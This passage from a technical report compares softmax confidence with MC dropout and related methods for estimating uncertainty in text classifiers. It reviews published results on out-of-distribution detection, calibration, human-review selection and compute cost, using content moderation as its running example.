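MC dropout has the same problem. Each dropout pass through a ReLU network is itself a ReLU network, so its prediction also settles as the input grows. *Know Your Limits* (2020) proves, under an assumption about the weights, that uncertainty scores computed from several passes or from an ensemble tend to fixed values far from the data, so they stop reflecting how far away the input is. These values could be high if the passes settle on different classes, or low if they agree.

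### Bounded inputs in text

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't directly apply to text classifiers. A text classifier turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers fixed during training, and BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images either, because pixel values have a maximum.

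Scaling up the embeddings in this way would also have almost no effect in BERT, because BERT applies layer normalisation to them before its first layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the numbers by 100 multiplies the standard deviation by 100 too, so the result stays the same.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. One layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps its expected output within a finite bound for every possible input, while networks without any can produce arbitrarily large outputs. The theorem is about regression, so its relevance to text classifiers is an inference. BERT's logits are bounded for a more direct reason. Its standard classifier passes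 a 768-number summary of the text through a function that keeps each number between −1 and 1, so with fixed weights in the final layer, the logits must also stay within a finite range.

Softmax can still be overconfident when the logits are limited, since a gap of 7 between two logits already gives a probability of 0.999. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixels of their scaled-up noise images back to the valid range, and normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. Those images were designed to cause overconfidence. Ordinary noise images got an average confidence between 0.46 and 0.83, depending on the training data. We need experiments to find out what happens with inputs that people actually send.

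### Better than chance on unfamiliar images

On images, softmax confidence separates familiar inputs from OOD ones better than chance, so it carries some information about unfamiliarity. AUROC here is the chance that a random familiar input has higher confidence than a random OOD one, so guessing would score 50%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) collected published results on images and found scores from 75% to 99%. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Two of the collected comparisons included MC dropout, which improved AUROC by 0.4 points in one and accuracy by 0.9 points in the other.

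Even the networks in Hein and colleagues' paper fit this pattern. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits and 0.65 on pictures of clothing, and its confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 97%. The two papers use "far from the training data" in different senses. Hein and colleagues mean an input with enormous values, while Pearce and colleagues mean an unfamiliar kind of image with normal pixel values.

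Pearce and colleagues explain the good scores by two tendencies of trained networks, both of which involve the last layer. This layer receives a list of activations $h$ and has a list of weights $w_k$ for each class. If we treat both as arrows in space and ignore the small constant that the layer adds, the logit of class $k$ is

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$$

where $\|h\|$ is the length of $h$ and $\theta_k$ is the angle between $h$ and $w_k$. A class gets a large logit when the activations are long and point in its direction.

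First, training tends to spread the class directions evenly. With three classes, the weight vectors are about 120 degrees apart; with $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is close to $-1/(K-1)$. Pearce and colleagues proved that this arrangement minimises the training loss under simplifying assumptions, such as equally common classes. They found roughly the same arrangement in trained networks, though with related classes, such as breeds of dog, closer together. An even spread leaves wide zones of low confidence between the classes, where OOD inputs can land.

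One experiment tested whether the arrangement matters by fixing the final-layer weights of a small network in various patterns and training the rest on three classes of digit. Accuracy was about 99.5% for every pattern, but only evenly spread weights and freely learned weights gave a high AUROC for distinguishing the digits from pictures of clothing. A bad arrangement can even give higher confidence to the input that matches its class less well. In a numerical example with two input vectors of equal length, the worse match had a confidence of 0.70 and the better match had 0.67.

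The second tendency is filtering, in which a deep network keeps the features that help to separate its training classes and discards most of the rest. An unfamiliar input contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its activations tend to be shorter or to point between the class directions. For example, a recipe might contain few of the features used by a news classifier trained on sport, politics and finance. Pearce and colleagues tested this by feeding a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns it assigned to each digit with the highest confidence were noisy but had recognisable features of that digit. In another experiment, deeper networks were better at detecting OOD images even after accuracy had stopped improving.

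### Activation length as a temperature

The softmax formula shows why shorter activations lower the confidence. Write $h = r\,u$, where $r$ is the length and $u$ is an arrow of length 1 in the same direction. Then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,r\,(w_k\cdot u)}}{\sum_j e^{\,r\,(w_j\cdot u)}}$$

The activation length $r$ multiplies every logit, as $1/T$ does in temperature scaling, so halving $r$ has the same effect as a temperature of 2. Temperature scaling uses one $T$ for all texts, but $r$ varies from text to text, so it can lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs without lowering it on familiar ones. The formula also explains the theorem about ReLU networks, because scaling up the input increases $r$, which has the same effect as a temperature close to zero.

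Shorter activations can still produce a confident prediction. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often move towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, that prediction matches the frequency of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, the confidence would be 0.1. But only 9.6% of comments in Kivlichan and colleagues' training data were toxic, so a classifier whose predictions reached the constant would label every unfamiliar comment acceptable with a confidence of about 0.90. Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs is therefore more likely in benchmarks with balanced classes than in moderation.

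### Temperature and the ranking of inputs

Since activation length acts like a temperature, it might seem that fitting a temperature could also help to find unfamiliar texts. With two classes it cannot, because the order of the texts stays the same, as it did for the 100 example predictions. If $g$ is the gap between the larger and the smaller logit, the softmax confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

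For any positive $T$, a larger gap gives a higher confidence, so temperature scaling does not change how texts rank by confidence. A site that sends its 40 least certain comments to moderators will send the same 40 before and after scaling, and the risk-coverage curve stays the same. Scaling does change the confidence values, so it can change which comments fall below a fixed threshold.

Rounding creates a small exception. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a gap above about 17 rounds to a confidence of exactly 1, so very confident predictions can tie. Raising the temperature or ranking the texts by the gap itself separates them.

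With three or more classes, the order can change, and the two extremes show how. At very low temperatures, confidence ranks texts by the gap between the top two logits, because the other classes contribute almost nothing to the sum. At very high temperatures, the confidence is approximately

$$c \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{K\,T}$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit, so what counts is the lead of the top class over the average. A text with one close rival and many hopeless ones will rank low by the first measure and may rank high by the second. With two classes, the lead over the average is always half the gap, and the two orders are the same.

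### Causes of failure

An AUROC between 75% and 99% still leaves many OOD images with high confidence. To find out why, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet18, a common image network, on each of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. They changed the uncertainty score in steps and measured how much each change improved the AUROC.

The experiment first used predictive entropy to detect unfamiliar images. Dividing the logits by 10 beforehand would break any ties caused by rounding, but it made no difference on these networks. The experiment then replaced entropy with a density score. A mixture of normal distributions was fitted to the final activations of the training images, and an image counted as unfamiliar if its activations were improbable under the mixture. This score falls in every direction away from the training data, including directions in which softmax confidence keeps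 rising. It also stays high for ambiguous images if the training data contained similar ones. The improvement over entropy therefore combines two effects, fewer unfamiliar images missed because softmax was confident about them and fewer familiar images flagged because they were ambiguous.

They attributed the remaining shortfall from 100% to overlap, which occurs when the network gives an OOD image nearly the same final activations as a training image. No score computed from those activations can then separate the two images. In one of their examples, a network trained on three kinds of clothing, including ankle boots, confidently classified handwritten digits as boots.

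| Training data | AUROC of entropy (%) | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity (points) | Lost to overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.3 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.7 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 85.7 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 80.6 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

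On average, overlap accounted for a loss of 7.4 points, and extrapolation and ambiguity together accounted for 4.2. Overlap was the smaller problem for digits and clothing but by far the larger one for CIFAR-100. The method also tends to overestimate overlap, because any error in fitting the mixture counts towards it. Even so, the common explanation that confidence rises sharply in regions without training data accounts for less than half of the failures on the harder datasets.

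Overlap in the final activations also makes last-layer dropout fail, because it reuses the same activations in every pass. Full dropout might do better because it recomputes them each time. Pearce and colleagues suggest studying whether MC dropout and ensembles work by strengthening the two tendencies that already make softmax confidence useful.

Their second experiment used EfficientNetB1, a network pretrained on the large ImageNet collection, and fine-tuned it on five smaller datasets, including satellite photographs, pets and flowers. Softmax confidence now had an average AUROC of 99.0% and the density score reached 100.0%, which shows that overlap can be very small in a pretrained network. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from pretraining, because the network and the datasets also changed, and satellite photographs are easy to tell from pets.

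### Data with many ambiguous cases

Pearce and colleagues used datasets on which people rarely disagree about the label. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue that softmax entropy fails as a measure of epistemic uncertainty once the training data contain many ambiguous cases. Their dataset, Dirty-MNIST, adds digits with several plausible labels to the ordinary ones. A network should be unsure about an ambiguous digit, so its entropy on that digit is as high as on many OOD images. With pictures of clothing as the OOD images, softmax entropy had an AUROC of 83% to 84% on three networks, whereas Pearce and colleagues got about 94% with ordinary digits.

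A density score reached 99.9% on one of the three networks, a ResNet-18 trained with a constraint that helps keep different inputs apart in the final layer. On an older and simpler network without the constraint, it reached only 71%, which is worse than entropy. Replacing softmax with density therefore does not solve the problem if the network's activations overlap.

Mukhoti and colleagues also argue mathematically that when two inputs have about the same total uncertainty, at least some members of an ensemble will give lower entropy to the input with more epistemic uncertainty. The two comments from the discussion of MC dropout can illustrate this if we suppose that the two probabilities for each comment come from two separately trained networks. Comments A (0.60 from both networks) and B (0.99 and 0.21) have the same total entropy, 0.673, but part of B's total comes from disagreement between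 the networks. Each network's own entropy is therefore lower for B (0.056 and 0.514) than for A (0.673). A ranking based on either network alone would place B as the more certain comment, even though the networks disagree on it.

Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, but reply that the proposition concerns only some members of an ensemble and that they expect the average entropy across members to rise on OOD data. The proposition also requires the total uncertainty of the inputs to be equal, so a single network may still rank an unfamiliar input and a familiar one correctly if the unfamiliar input has a higher total. Pearce and colleagues add that engineers can check for ambiguity by looking at accuracy, since a classifier that is nearly always right cannot have many ambiguous cases in its data.

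The mixing does little harm in content moderation, but someone choosing which examples to label next wants only those that would improve the model. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool that had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. The classifier never exceeded about 50% accuracy when examples were chosen by softmax entropy, but it reached 70% with 240 labelled examples when they were chosen by density. Toxicity labels, on which raters often disagree, probably resemble Dirty-MNIST more than clean digits.

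In one test in the same paper, softmax entropy did no better than chance. With networks trained on ImageNet, its AUROC was between 50% and 51% on ImageNet-O, a set of images from unknown classes. ImageNet-O was built from images that an existing network had confidently mistaken for known classes, so a poor score was likely. Ensembles of three networks reached at most 58%.

### Evidence from text

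All the diagnostic experiments on extrapolation and overlap used images. The results that Pearce and colleagues collected include one for text, an AUROC of 94% for Hendrycks and Gimpel's film-review classifier. That classifier predates pretrained encoders, and some of the unfamiliar texts it was tested on were product reviews, which count as dataset shift in this report.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) came closer to measuring overlap in a modern text model. They used RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder similar to BERT, and scored each text by the distance between its internal representation and those of the training texts. The familiar texts were posts from 20 Newsgroups, and the unfamiliar ones came from seven other datasets. Before fine-tuning, the distance to the nearest training texts separated the two groups almost perfectly, with AUROCs from 98.8% to 100%. After ordinary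 fine-tuning on the newsgroup topics, the AUROCs fell to between 92.2% and 97.3%.

Fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the unfamiliar texts came from the same source but belonged to new classes. With news headlines on topics left out of training, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 81.6% to 92.5%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning acts as a filter. Pretrained representations keep many general features of a text, such as its style and source, which help to recognise a different kind of document. Fine-tuning gives more weight to the features that separate topics, and these distinguish a new topic from the old ones.

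These results do not carry over directly to softmax confidence, because a distance score and a softmax score can differ in which texts they flag. Uppaal and colleagues attribute the weaker scores after fine-tuning to the way it splits the training texts into one cluster per class, so that unfamiliar texts end up in the spaces between similar clusters. These texts are hard to detect with a distance score because they are close to familiar ones. Softmax confidence should be fairly low for them, because the boundaries between classes run through those spaces. The errors it misses would come from unfamiliar texts that land inside a cluster.

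## The direct comparison on familiar text

Softmax confidence can separate correct predictions from errors well on familiar text, even for very simple classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained small networks to sort newsgroup posts into 15 subjects and Reuters news stories into either 6 or 40 subjects. AUROC, the chance that a correct prediction had higher confidence than a wrong one, was 89% for the newsgroup posts and the 6 Reuters subjects, and 91% for the 40 Reuters subjects. However, wrong predictions averaged 53% confidence on the newsgroup posts and 77% on the 6 Reuters subjects, so a confidence threshold that works for one classifier may let through many of another's errors. These experiments did not include MC dropout.

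### Dropout entropy and human review

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification*, introduced dropout entropy to choose which documents a person should check. The method counts how many passes predict each class and uses the entropy of those counts as the uncertainty score. If there are more than ten classes, it first discards the counts for roughly the third of the classes predicted least often, so that stray predictions do not affect the score. They ran 100 passes for each document through a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over groups of neighbouring words. The network had one dropout layer, just before the final layer.

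They measured success with the F1 score. For one class, precision $P$ is the share of texts assigned to the class that belong there, recall $R$ is the share of the class's texts that the model finds, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the texts and equals accuracy when every text has exactly one class.

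On 20 Newsgroups, removing the 30% most uncertain posts raised micro F1 from 0.78 on all posts to 0.92 on the remaining 70%. If people labelled the removed posts perfectly, accuracy across all posts would be 0.94. Some of the improvement came from metric learning, a change in training that pulls texts of the same class together in the network's internal representation and pushes different classes apart. Without it, dropout entropy raised micro F1 from 0.76 to 0.89, while a standard MC dropout score reached 0.85.

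The choice of score mattered much less on IMDb film reviews, which have only two classes. With 40% of the reviews removed, dropout entropy, standard MC dropout and a simple single-pass score all gave an accuracy of about 0.97. Zhang and colleagues did not test softmax confidence, so we cannot tell from their results whether the 100 passes were worth running.

### Five datasets and two classifiers

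Holm and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2022 and published a journal version in 2023. They used five datasets:

- 20 Newsgroups, with posts on 20 subjects.
- IMDb, with positive and negative film reviews.
- Amazon, with reviews of sports and outdoor products rated from one to five stars.
- SST-2, with single sentences labelled positive or negative.
- Wiki, with Wikipedia texts that either need a citation or do not.

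For four of the datasets, they split the texts at random into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. SST-2 came with its own split, but its test labels are not public, so they tested on its 872-sentence validation set. Random splits keep the test data very similar to the training data. For instance, newsgroup posts often quote earlier posts from the same discussion, and a random split can put the original in the training set and the reply in the test set.

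One classifier copied the CNN of Zhang and colleagues and took GloVe word vectors as input, which represent each word with the same list of numbers in every context. The other used BERT instead of GloVe. Holm and colleagues first trained BERT further on each dataset by having it predict hidden words, then passed its embeddings to a four-layer CNN that learned the labels. Engineers more often train BERT itself on the labels, which usually gives over 90% accuracy on SST-2. The BERT-CNN reached only 74%, no better than the GloVe version, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

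Holm and colleagues used last-layer dropout in both classifiers to make the comparison fairer on compute, and they acknowledge that full dropout might give better uncertainty estimates. They also left out temperature scaling, so they compared a low-compute form of MC dropout with uncorrected softmax confidence.

They chose 50 passes after trying several numbers on 20 Newsgroups. Macro F1 was 0.821 with one pass, 0.862 with 10, 0.859 with 50 and 0.857 with 1,000, which shows no benefit beyond 10 passes. F1 moved up and down by as much as 0.008 between 10 and 1,000 passes, which gives a sense of how much the results vary by chance.

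The dropout rate made little difference to this measure either. After removing the least certain 40% of posts, macro F1 was between 0.948 and 0.950 for every rate from 0.1 to 0.5, and the study used 0.5. But F1 is a poor guide for choosing a rate for calibration, because a higher rate can lower the averaged confidence without changing the predicted class.

### Removing the least certain texts

The table gives the BERT-CNN's scores on the texts left after removing the least certain 40%. "Averaged MC dropout" means an uncertainty estimate based on the mean of the 50 softmax outputs.

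| Dataset and measure | All texts | Softmax confidence | Dropout entropy | Averaged MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (macro F1) | 0.858 | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.949 |
| IMDb (macro F1) | 0.936 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Amazon (accuracy) | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.868 | 0.861 |
| Wiki (macro F1) | 0.923 | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| SST-2 (macro F1) | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.843 |

The "All texts" column uses the ordinary single pass. MC dropout started from almost the same scores, at most 0.004 away.

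Softmax confidence was best or nearly best on every dataset. Across both classifiers, it had the highest score in six of the ten comparisons at this level of removal. Some of its leads are too small to mean much. About 2,400 newsgroup posts remain after removing 40%, so the 0.004 gap between softmax confidence and dropout entropy is roughly nine posts. With GloVe, dropout entropy was slightly ahead, at 0.942 against 0.940. On SST-2, the two methods differ by about one sentence.

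The gaps on IMDb and Amazon are too large to dismiss in this way. After removing 40% of the IMDb reviews, 6,000 remain, with about 36 errors under softmax confidence and about 120 under dropout entropy. Ties probably explain the difference. With two classes, all 50 passes will agree on most reviews, and those reviews all get an entropy of exactly zero. Once the reviews on which the passes disagree are gone, dropout entropy cannot rank the rest. Its macro F1 was 0.979 after removing 20% of the reviews and 0.980 after removing 40%, while softmax confidence went from 0.985 to 0.994. In the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, dropout entropy kept improving on IMDb up to 40%, so the effect must depend on how often the passes disagree.

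On Amazon, the lead of 0.016 over dropout entropy amounts to more than 500 of the 33,000 remaining reviews. The choice of test reviews is unlikely to explain this lead, but another training run could change it.

The low score of averaged MC dropout on 20 Newsgroups is harder to explain. Averaging produces 20 class probabilities, and Holm and colleagues do not specify how they turn these into one number for the ranking. On 20 Newsgroups, IMDb and Amazon, their results for averaged MC dropout are within 0.0021 of those for a different score, the variance of the final layer's outputs in a single pass, with both classifiers. The weak result may therefore come from how they summarised the probabilities. If they had used the maximum mean probability, averaged MC dropout might have matched softmax confidence.

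A later experiment gives some support for this explanation. *Towards More Accurate Uncertainty Estimation In Text Classification* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested a method that trains the classifier on blends of two texts (mix-up), trains two copies of the network to agree with each other, and adds a penalty for texts whose internal representation lies far from the training data. The simplest version bases uncertainty only on the highest class probability after averaging over dropout passes. Its listed settings give the second text in each blend a weight of zero, so if they are correct, this version is ordinary MC dropout. This version reached a macro F1 of 0.923 on 20 Newsgroups after removing 40% of posts, against 0.900 for dropout entropy.

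### Accuracy and macro F1 on Amazon

The choice of evaluation metric can reverse a result on Amazon reviews. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.84 when they removed the 40% of reviews with the highest dropout entropy. He and colleagues applied the same method to the same dataset with a similar CNN but measured macro F1, which fell from 0.438 to 0.428.

Both results can be true because the star ratings are unevenly distributed. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews have five stars and 20 have two, and the classifier gets 76 of the five-star reviews and 10 of the two-star reviews right. Accuracy is 0.86 and macro F1 is 0.75. If the 10 correctly classified two-star reviews are removed, along with 4 misclassified five-star reviews and 6 misclassified two-star reviews, then 76 of the remaining 80 predictions are right. Accuracy rises to 0.95, but macro F1 falls to 0.49 because the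 classifier gets all 4 remaining two-star reviews wrong.

Holm and colleagues reported accuracy for Amazon but not macro F1, so we can't tell from their tables whether softmax confidence would also improve macro F1 there. A company looking for rare one-star complaints about dangerous products would need to know this before using softmax confidence to decide which reviews to skip.

He and colleagues' full method raised macro F1 on Amazon from 0.435 to 0.550. With XLNet, a pretrained model, most of the improvement came from the distance penalty. After removing 40% of the examples, macro F1 was 0.439 with mix-up alone and 0.501 with the penalty added. The distance from the training data evidently contained information that the averaged dropout probabilities lacked. He and colleagues compared their method only with dropout entropy, with and without metric learning, so the size of any advantage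 over softmax confidence is unknown.

### Calibration

With the BERT-CNN, Holm and colleagues found a lower ECE for softmax confidence than for averaged MC dropout on every dataset except Amazon.

| Dataset | Accuracy (softmax) | ECE, softmax confidence | ECE, averaged MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.864 | 0.0253 | 0.0275 |
| IMDb | 0.936 | 0.0043 | 0.0061 |
| Amazon | 0.747 | 0.0097 | 0.0083 |
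| Wiki | 0.923 | 0.0279 | 0.0370 |
| SST-2 | 0.744 | 0.0472 | 0.0535 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which says that MC dropout gives the best uncertainty estimates and that softmax confidence is competitive and sometimes better. The removal test does not support ranking MC dropout first either. Later work has repeated that ranking, including *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026), which reports it as an experimental finding.

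Holm and colleagues had expected ECE to favour softmax confidence because a highly accurate model can have a low ECE even when it is overconfident. On IMDb, where the classifier is right 93.6% of the time, giving every prediction a confidence of 1 would produce an ECE of only 0.064. This is much less of a concern on Amazon and SST-2, where doing the same would produce an ECE of about 0.25. The actual ECEs for softmax confidence on these two datasets were far lower, at 0.01 and 0.05.

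On 20 Newsgroups, softmax gave higher average confidence than averaged MC dropout but had a slightly lower ECE. If both methods had been overconfident throughout, the more confident one would have had the higher ECE, so MC dropout seems to have made some predictions underconfident. Averaging helps an overconfident classifier but can make one that is already close to calibrated underconfident. The low ECE of the uncorrected softmax also suggests that temperature scaling would have improved calibration only slightly on most of these datasets.

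Small test sets make the differences less certain. With ten confidence bins and two classes, only the five bins above 0.5 contain predictions, so each would hold about 170 of the 872 SST-2 sentences. Accuracy in a bin of that size varies enough by chance that even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE between 0.02 and 0.03. The difference between the methods, 0.006, is well below that, although testing both on the same sentences cancels part of the noise.

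The tables also give only one result per method and dataset, so they don't show how much it would change if the classifier were retrained. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-specific or Uncertainty-aware models*, measured this variation by training each classifier ten times on six English and French biomedical datasets. They used BERT, its French counterpart CamemBERT and biomedical versions of both, and applied MC dropout only at the classification layer. ECE for plain BERT on medical abstracts was 0.139, with a spread of 0.016 between runs, which is larger than the biggest gap between methods in the table above (0.009).

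The direction of the difference also varied. In eight comparisons across four of these datasets, MC dropout had the lower average ECE in five and the plain classifier in three. Two of those three were on spoken drug prescriptions, where the biomedical model's ECE was 0.39 without MC dropout and 0.51 with it. Accuracy was 80% and 89%, so calibration errors this large must come mostly from too little confidence, and averaging tends to lower confidence further. When Sinha and colleagues ranked all the classifiers on each dataset, they found no significant difference in ECE between plain classifiers and three types of Bayesian classifier, but the Bayesian types tended to do better on several measures of uncertainty taken together. Their MC dropout used only three passes, which adds noise and may have hidden a small benefit.

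### Running time

Holm and colleagues describe softmax confidence as about ten times faster than MC dropout, but in their measurements it was 12 to 272 times faster. The times below cover the forward passes for the whole test set.

| Dataset | Test texts (approx.) | MC dropout (seconds) | Softmax (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 900 | 1.008 | 0.004 | 272 |
| Wiki | 4,000 | 1.115 | 0.015 | 75 |
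| 20 Newsgroups | 4,000 | 1.088 | 0.013 | 84 |
| IMDb | 10,000 | 1.386 | 0.039 | 36 |
| Amazon | 54,500 | 4.913 | 0.407 | 12 |

MC dropout took about one second on each of the three smallest datasets, even though SST-2 has less than a quarter as many texts as the other two. Most of that second seems to be fixed start-up time, which inflates the ratio of MC dropout's time to softmax's on small datasets. Amazon has about 53,600 more texts than SST-2, and each extra text took around 0.073 milliseconds with MC dropout and 0.0075 with softmax. The ratio for these extra texts is about ten, so the figure in the text is reasonable for large datasets.

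The softmax times are too short to include BERT, however, so the measurements must start after BERT has produced its embeddings. With 85 million weights, BERT would need about 70 trillion arithmetic operations for a single pass over 4,000 newsgroup posts of only 100 tokens each. Holm and colleagues used a Tesla K80 graphics card, which can perform fewer than ten trillion per second. BERT alone would therefore take at least seven seconds, but the reported softmax time was 0.013 seconds.

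Last-layer dropout also runs BERT only once, so both methods need those seven seconds. Including them raises the time on 20 Newsgroups from 0.013 to about 7.0 seconds for softmax confidence and from 1.09 to about 8.1 seconds for last-layer dropout, which makes dropout about 15% slower. A news site that already runs BERT on every comment would therefore save little time by dropping the extra last-layer passes. The better reason to prefer softmax confidence here is that those passes did not improve the results.

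Counting the votes for dropout entropy took additional time, from 3.5 seconds on SST-2 to 216 seconds on IMDb. The delay probably comes from inefficient code, since counting took only 194 seconds on Amazon, which has more classes and more than five times as many test reviews as IMDb. Averaging the probabilities took less than 0.002 seconds on every dataset.

Full dropout would add computing time. Holm and colleagues suggest that a slower method may still be appropriate in critical settings such as health care, but they did not test full dropout or medical text. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) found that MC dropout beat softmax confidence at flagging doubtful predictions of patient deaths but did worse than random selection at flagging doubtful medical code assignments.

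### Noise in the embeddings

MC dropout had a clear advantage in only one experiment. Holm and colleagues suspected that high accuracy was hiding softmax's overconfidence, so they made the task harder by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to the BERT embeddings of the 20 Newsgroups test posts, then measured calibration again. Accuracy fell, and softmax confidence was far too high for it, while the confidence from averaged MC dropout stayed much closer to the accuracy. They published this result only as a graph, without ECE values.

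They concluded that softmax confidence may be good enough when accuracy is high but unreliable when accuracy is low. Their other results do not support such a general rule. The BERT-CNN was right only about 75% of the time on Amazon and SST-2, yet softmax confidence was about as well calibrated as MC dropout on Amazon and slightly better calibrated on SST-2.

A better explanation is that the noise made the test data unlike the training data. A classifier trained on difficult reviews can learn that many of them are ambiguous and lower its confidence. The BERT-CNN was trained only on clean embeddings, so it could not learn to do the same for noisy ones. Temperature scaling on clean validation posts would probably not have prevented the failure, because softmax confidence was already fairly well calibrated on such posts and the fitted temperature would have been close to 1.

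MC dropout may have done better because each pass drops a random half of the units before the final layer. If the noise pushes a few units to extreme values, a pass that drops them can reach a different prediction, and disagreement between passes lowers the averaged confidence. Holm and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a dropout rate as high as 0.5 would lower confidence somewhat anyway.

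The experiment used one dataset and artificial noise. Real changes in language, such as new slang or a different topic, alter embeddings in patterns that random noise does not reproduce. These results give a moderator no reason to switch to last-layer dropout just because a classifier has only 75% accuracy on familiar comments. A moderator has more reason to distrust softmax confidence when incoming comments have started to differ from the training data, even if accuracy was high when the classifier was first tested.

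## Finding errors in fine-tuned transformers

BERT and most later encoders are transformers, which use attention to update each token's representation with information from the other tokens. Holm and colleagues attached a separate classifier to BERT and used dropout only before its final layer. Fine-tuning the whole encoder is more common. The encoder has dropout layers after the embeddings, in the attention steps and before the final layer, and full dropout switches on all of them.

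### Full dropout on three language tasks

Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021) found in *How Certain is Your Transformer?* that MC dropout helps identify texts that a fine-tuned transformer is likely to get wrong, but that ordinary MC dropout beat softmax confidence only when every dropout layer was on. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) therefore used all dropout layers in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, with 20 passes and a dropout rate of 10%.

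Their main model was ELECTRA, a pretrained encoder with 110 million weights. They fine-tuned it on three two-class tasks: deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a sentence is positive or negative (SST-2, with only 10% of its training data), and whether a sentence is acceptable English (CoLA). The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the area under the risk-coverage curve over six training runs. Lower values are better, and the scale differs between tasks.

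| Method | Passes | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 22.3 ± 8.1 | 17.9 ± 3.8 | 49.5 ± 3.7 |
| Softmax confidence, trained with a penalty on confident errors | 1 | 14.6 ± 1.6 | 14.6 ± 2.1 | 57.0 ± 9.7 |
| Full dropout, maximum mean probability | 20 | 14.4 ± 2.1 | 14.0 ± 2.2 | 43.0 ± 6.0 |
| Deep ensemble of five, maximum mean probability | 5 | 13.0 ± 2.6 | 12.1 ± 1.3 | 43.7 ± 4.3 |

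Full dropout lowered the area by 36% on MRPC, 22% on SST-2 and 13% on CoLA. If we treat the runs as independent, each difference is a little over two standard errors. That is modest evidence for any one task, but all three differences are in the same direction. Temperature scaling could not have produced these gains, because with two classes it leaves the ranking unchanged.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also counted how often a correct prediction looked less certain than a wrong one. On MRPC, this happened in 2.58% of all ordered pairs of texts with softmax confidence and 1.76% with full dropout. Accuracy was about 88%, so about 10% of ordered pairs have a correct prediction first and a wrong one second, and the two figures correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.75 and 0.83.

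The gain looks smaller when measured by its effect on human review. If experts label the 20% of MRPC pairs that full dropout ranks as least certain, accuracy rises from 88.4% to 96.0%, against 94.7% with softmax confidence. The test set has about 400 pairs, so the difference is about five pairs. Some of the gain comes from the penalty on confident errors that this version of full dropout also used in training. On MRPC and SST-2, the penalty alone made softmax confidence, which needs only a single pass, almost as good as ordinary full dropout, though it made the ranking worse on CoLA.

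How the 20 passes were combined made little difference. Mutual information scored 14.2, 13.0 and 45.1 on the three tasks, close to the scores for maximum mean probability, although in principle it ignores errors on which all passes agree. The shape of the softmax function probably explains this. With two classes, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between the logits changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is $0.24\,\delta$ at $p = 0.60$ and $0.01\,\delta$ at $p = 0.99$. The same amount of noise in the logits therefore makes uncertain predictions vary far more than confident ones, so disagreement between passes partly repeats what softmax confidence already measures.

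Full dropout did not help on every task. Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested named entity recognition (NER), which marks the words in a text that name people, places or organisations. When they scored each token separately, full dropout (6.04) was about the same as softmax confidence (6.08). Full dropout (15.8) did better than softmax confidence (18.8) at finding sentences with at least one mistake.

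### Choosing more varied dropout masks

To avoid the cost of full dropout, Shelmanov and colleagues looked for a way to get useful disagreement from the last layer alone. Ordinary dropout switches off units independently. If two units carry nearly the same information, dropping one of them changes little. Fedyanin, Tsymbalov and Panov (2020) had proposed choosing masks that keep units with different behaviour, using a determinantal point process. It keeps exactly the set of units $S$ with probability

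$$P(S) = \frac{\det(C_S)}{\det(C + I)}$$

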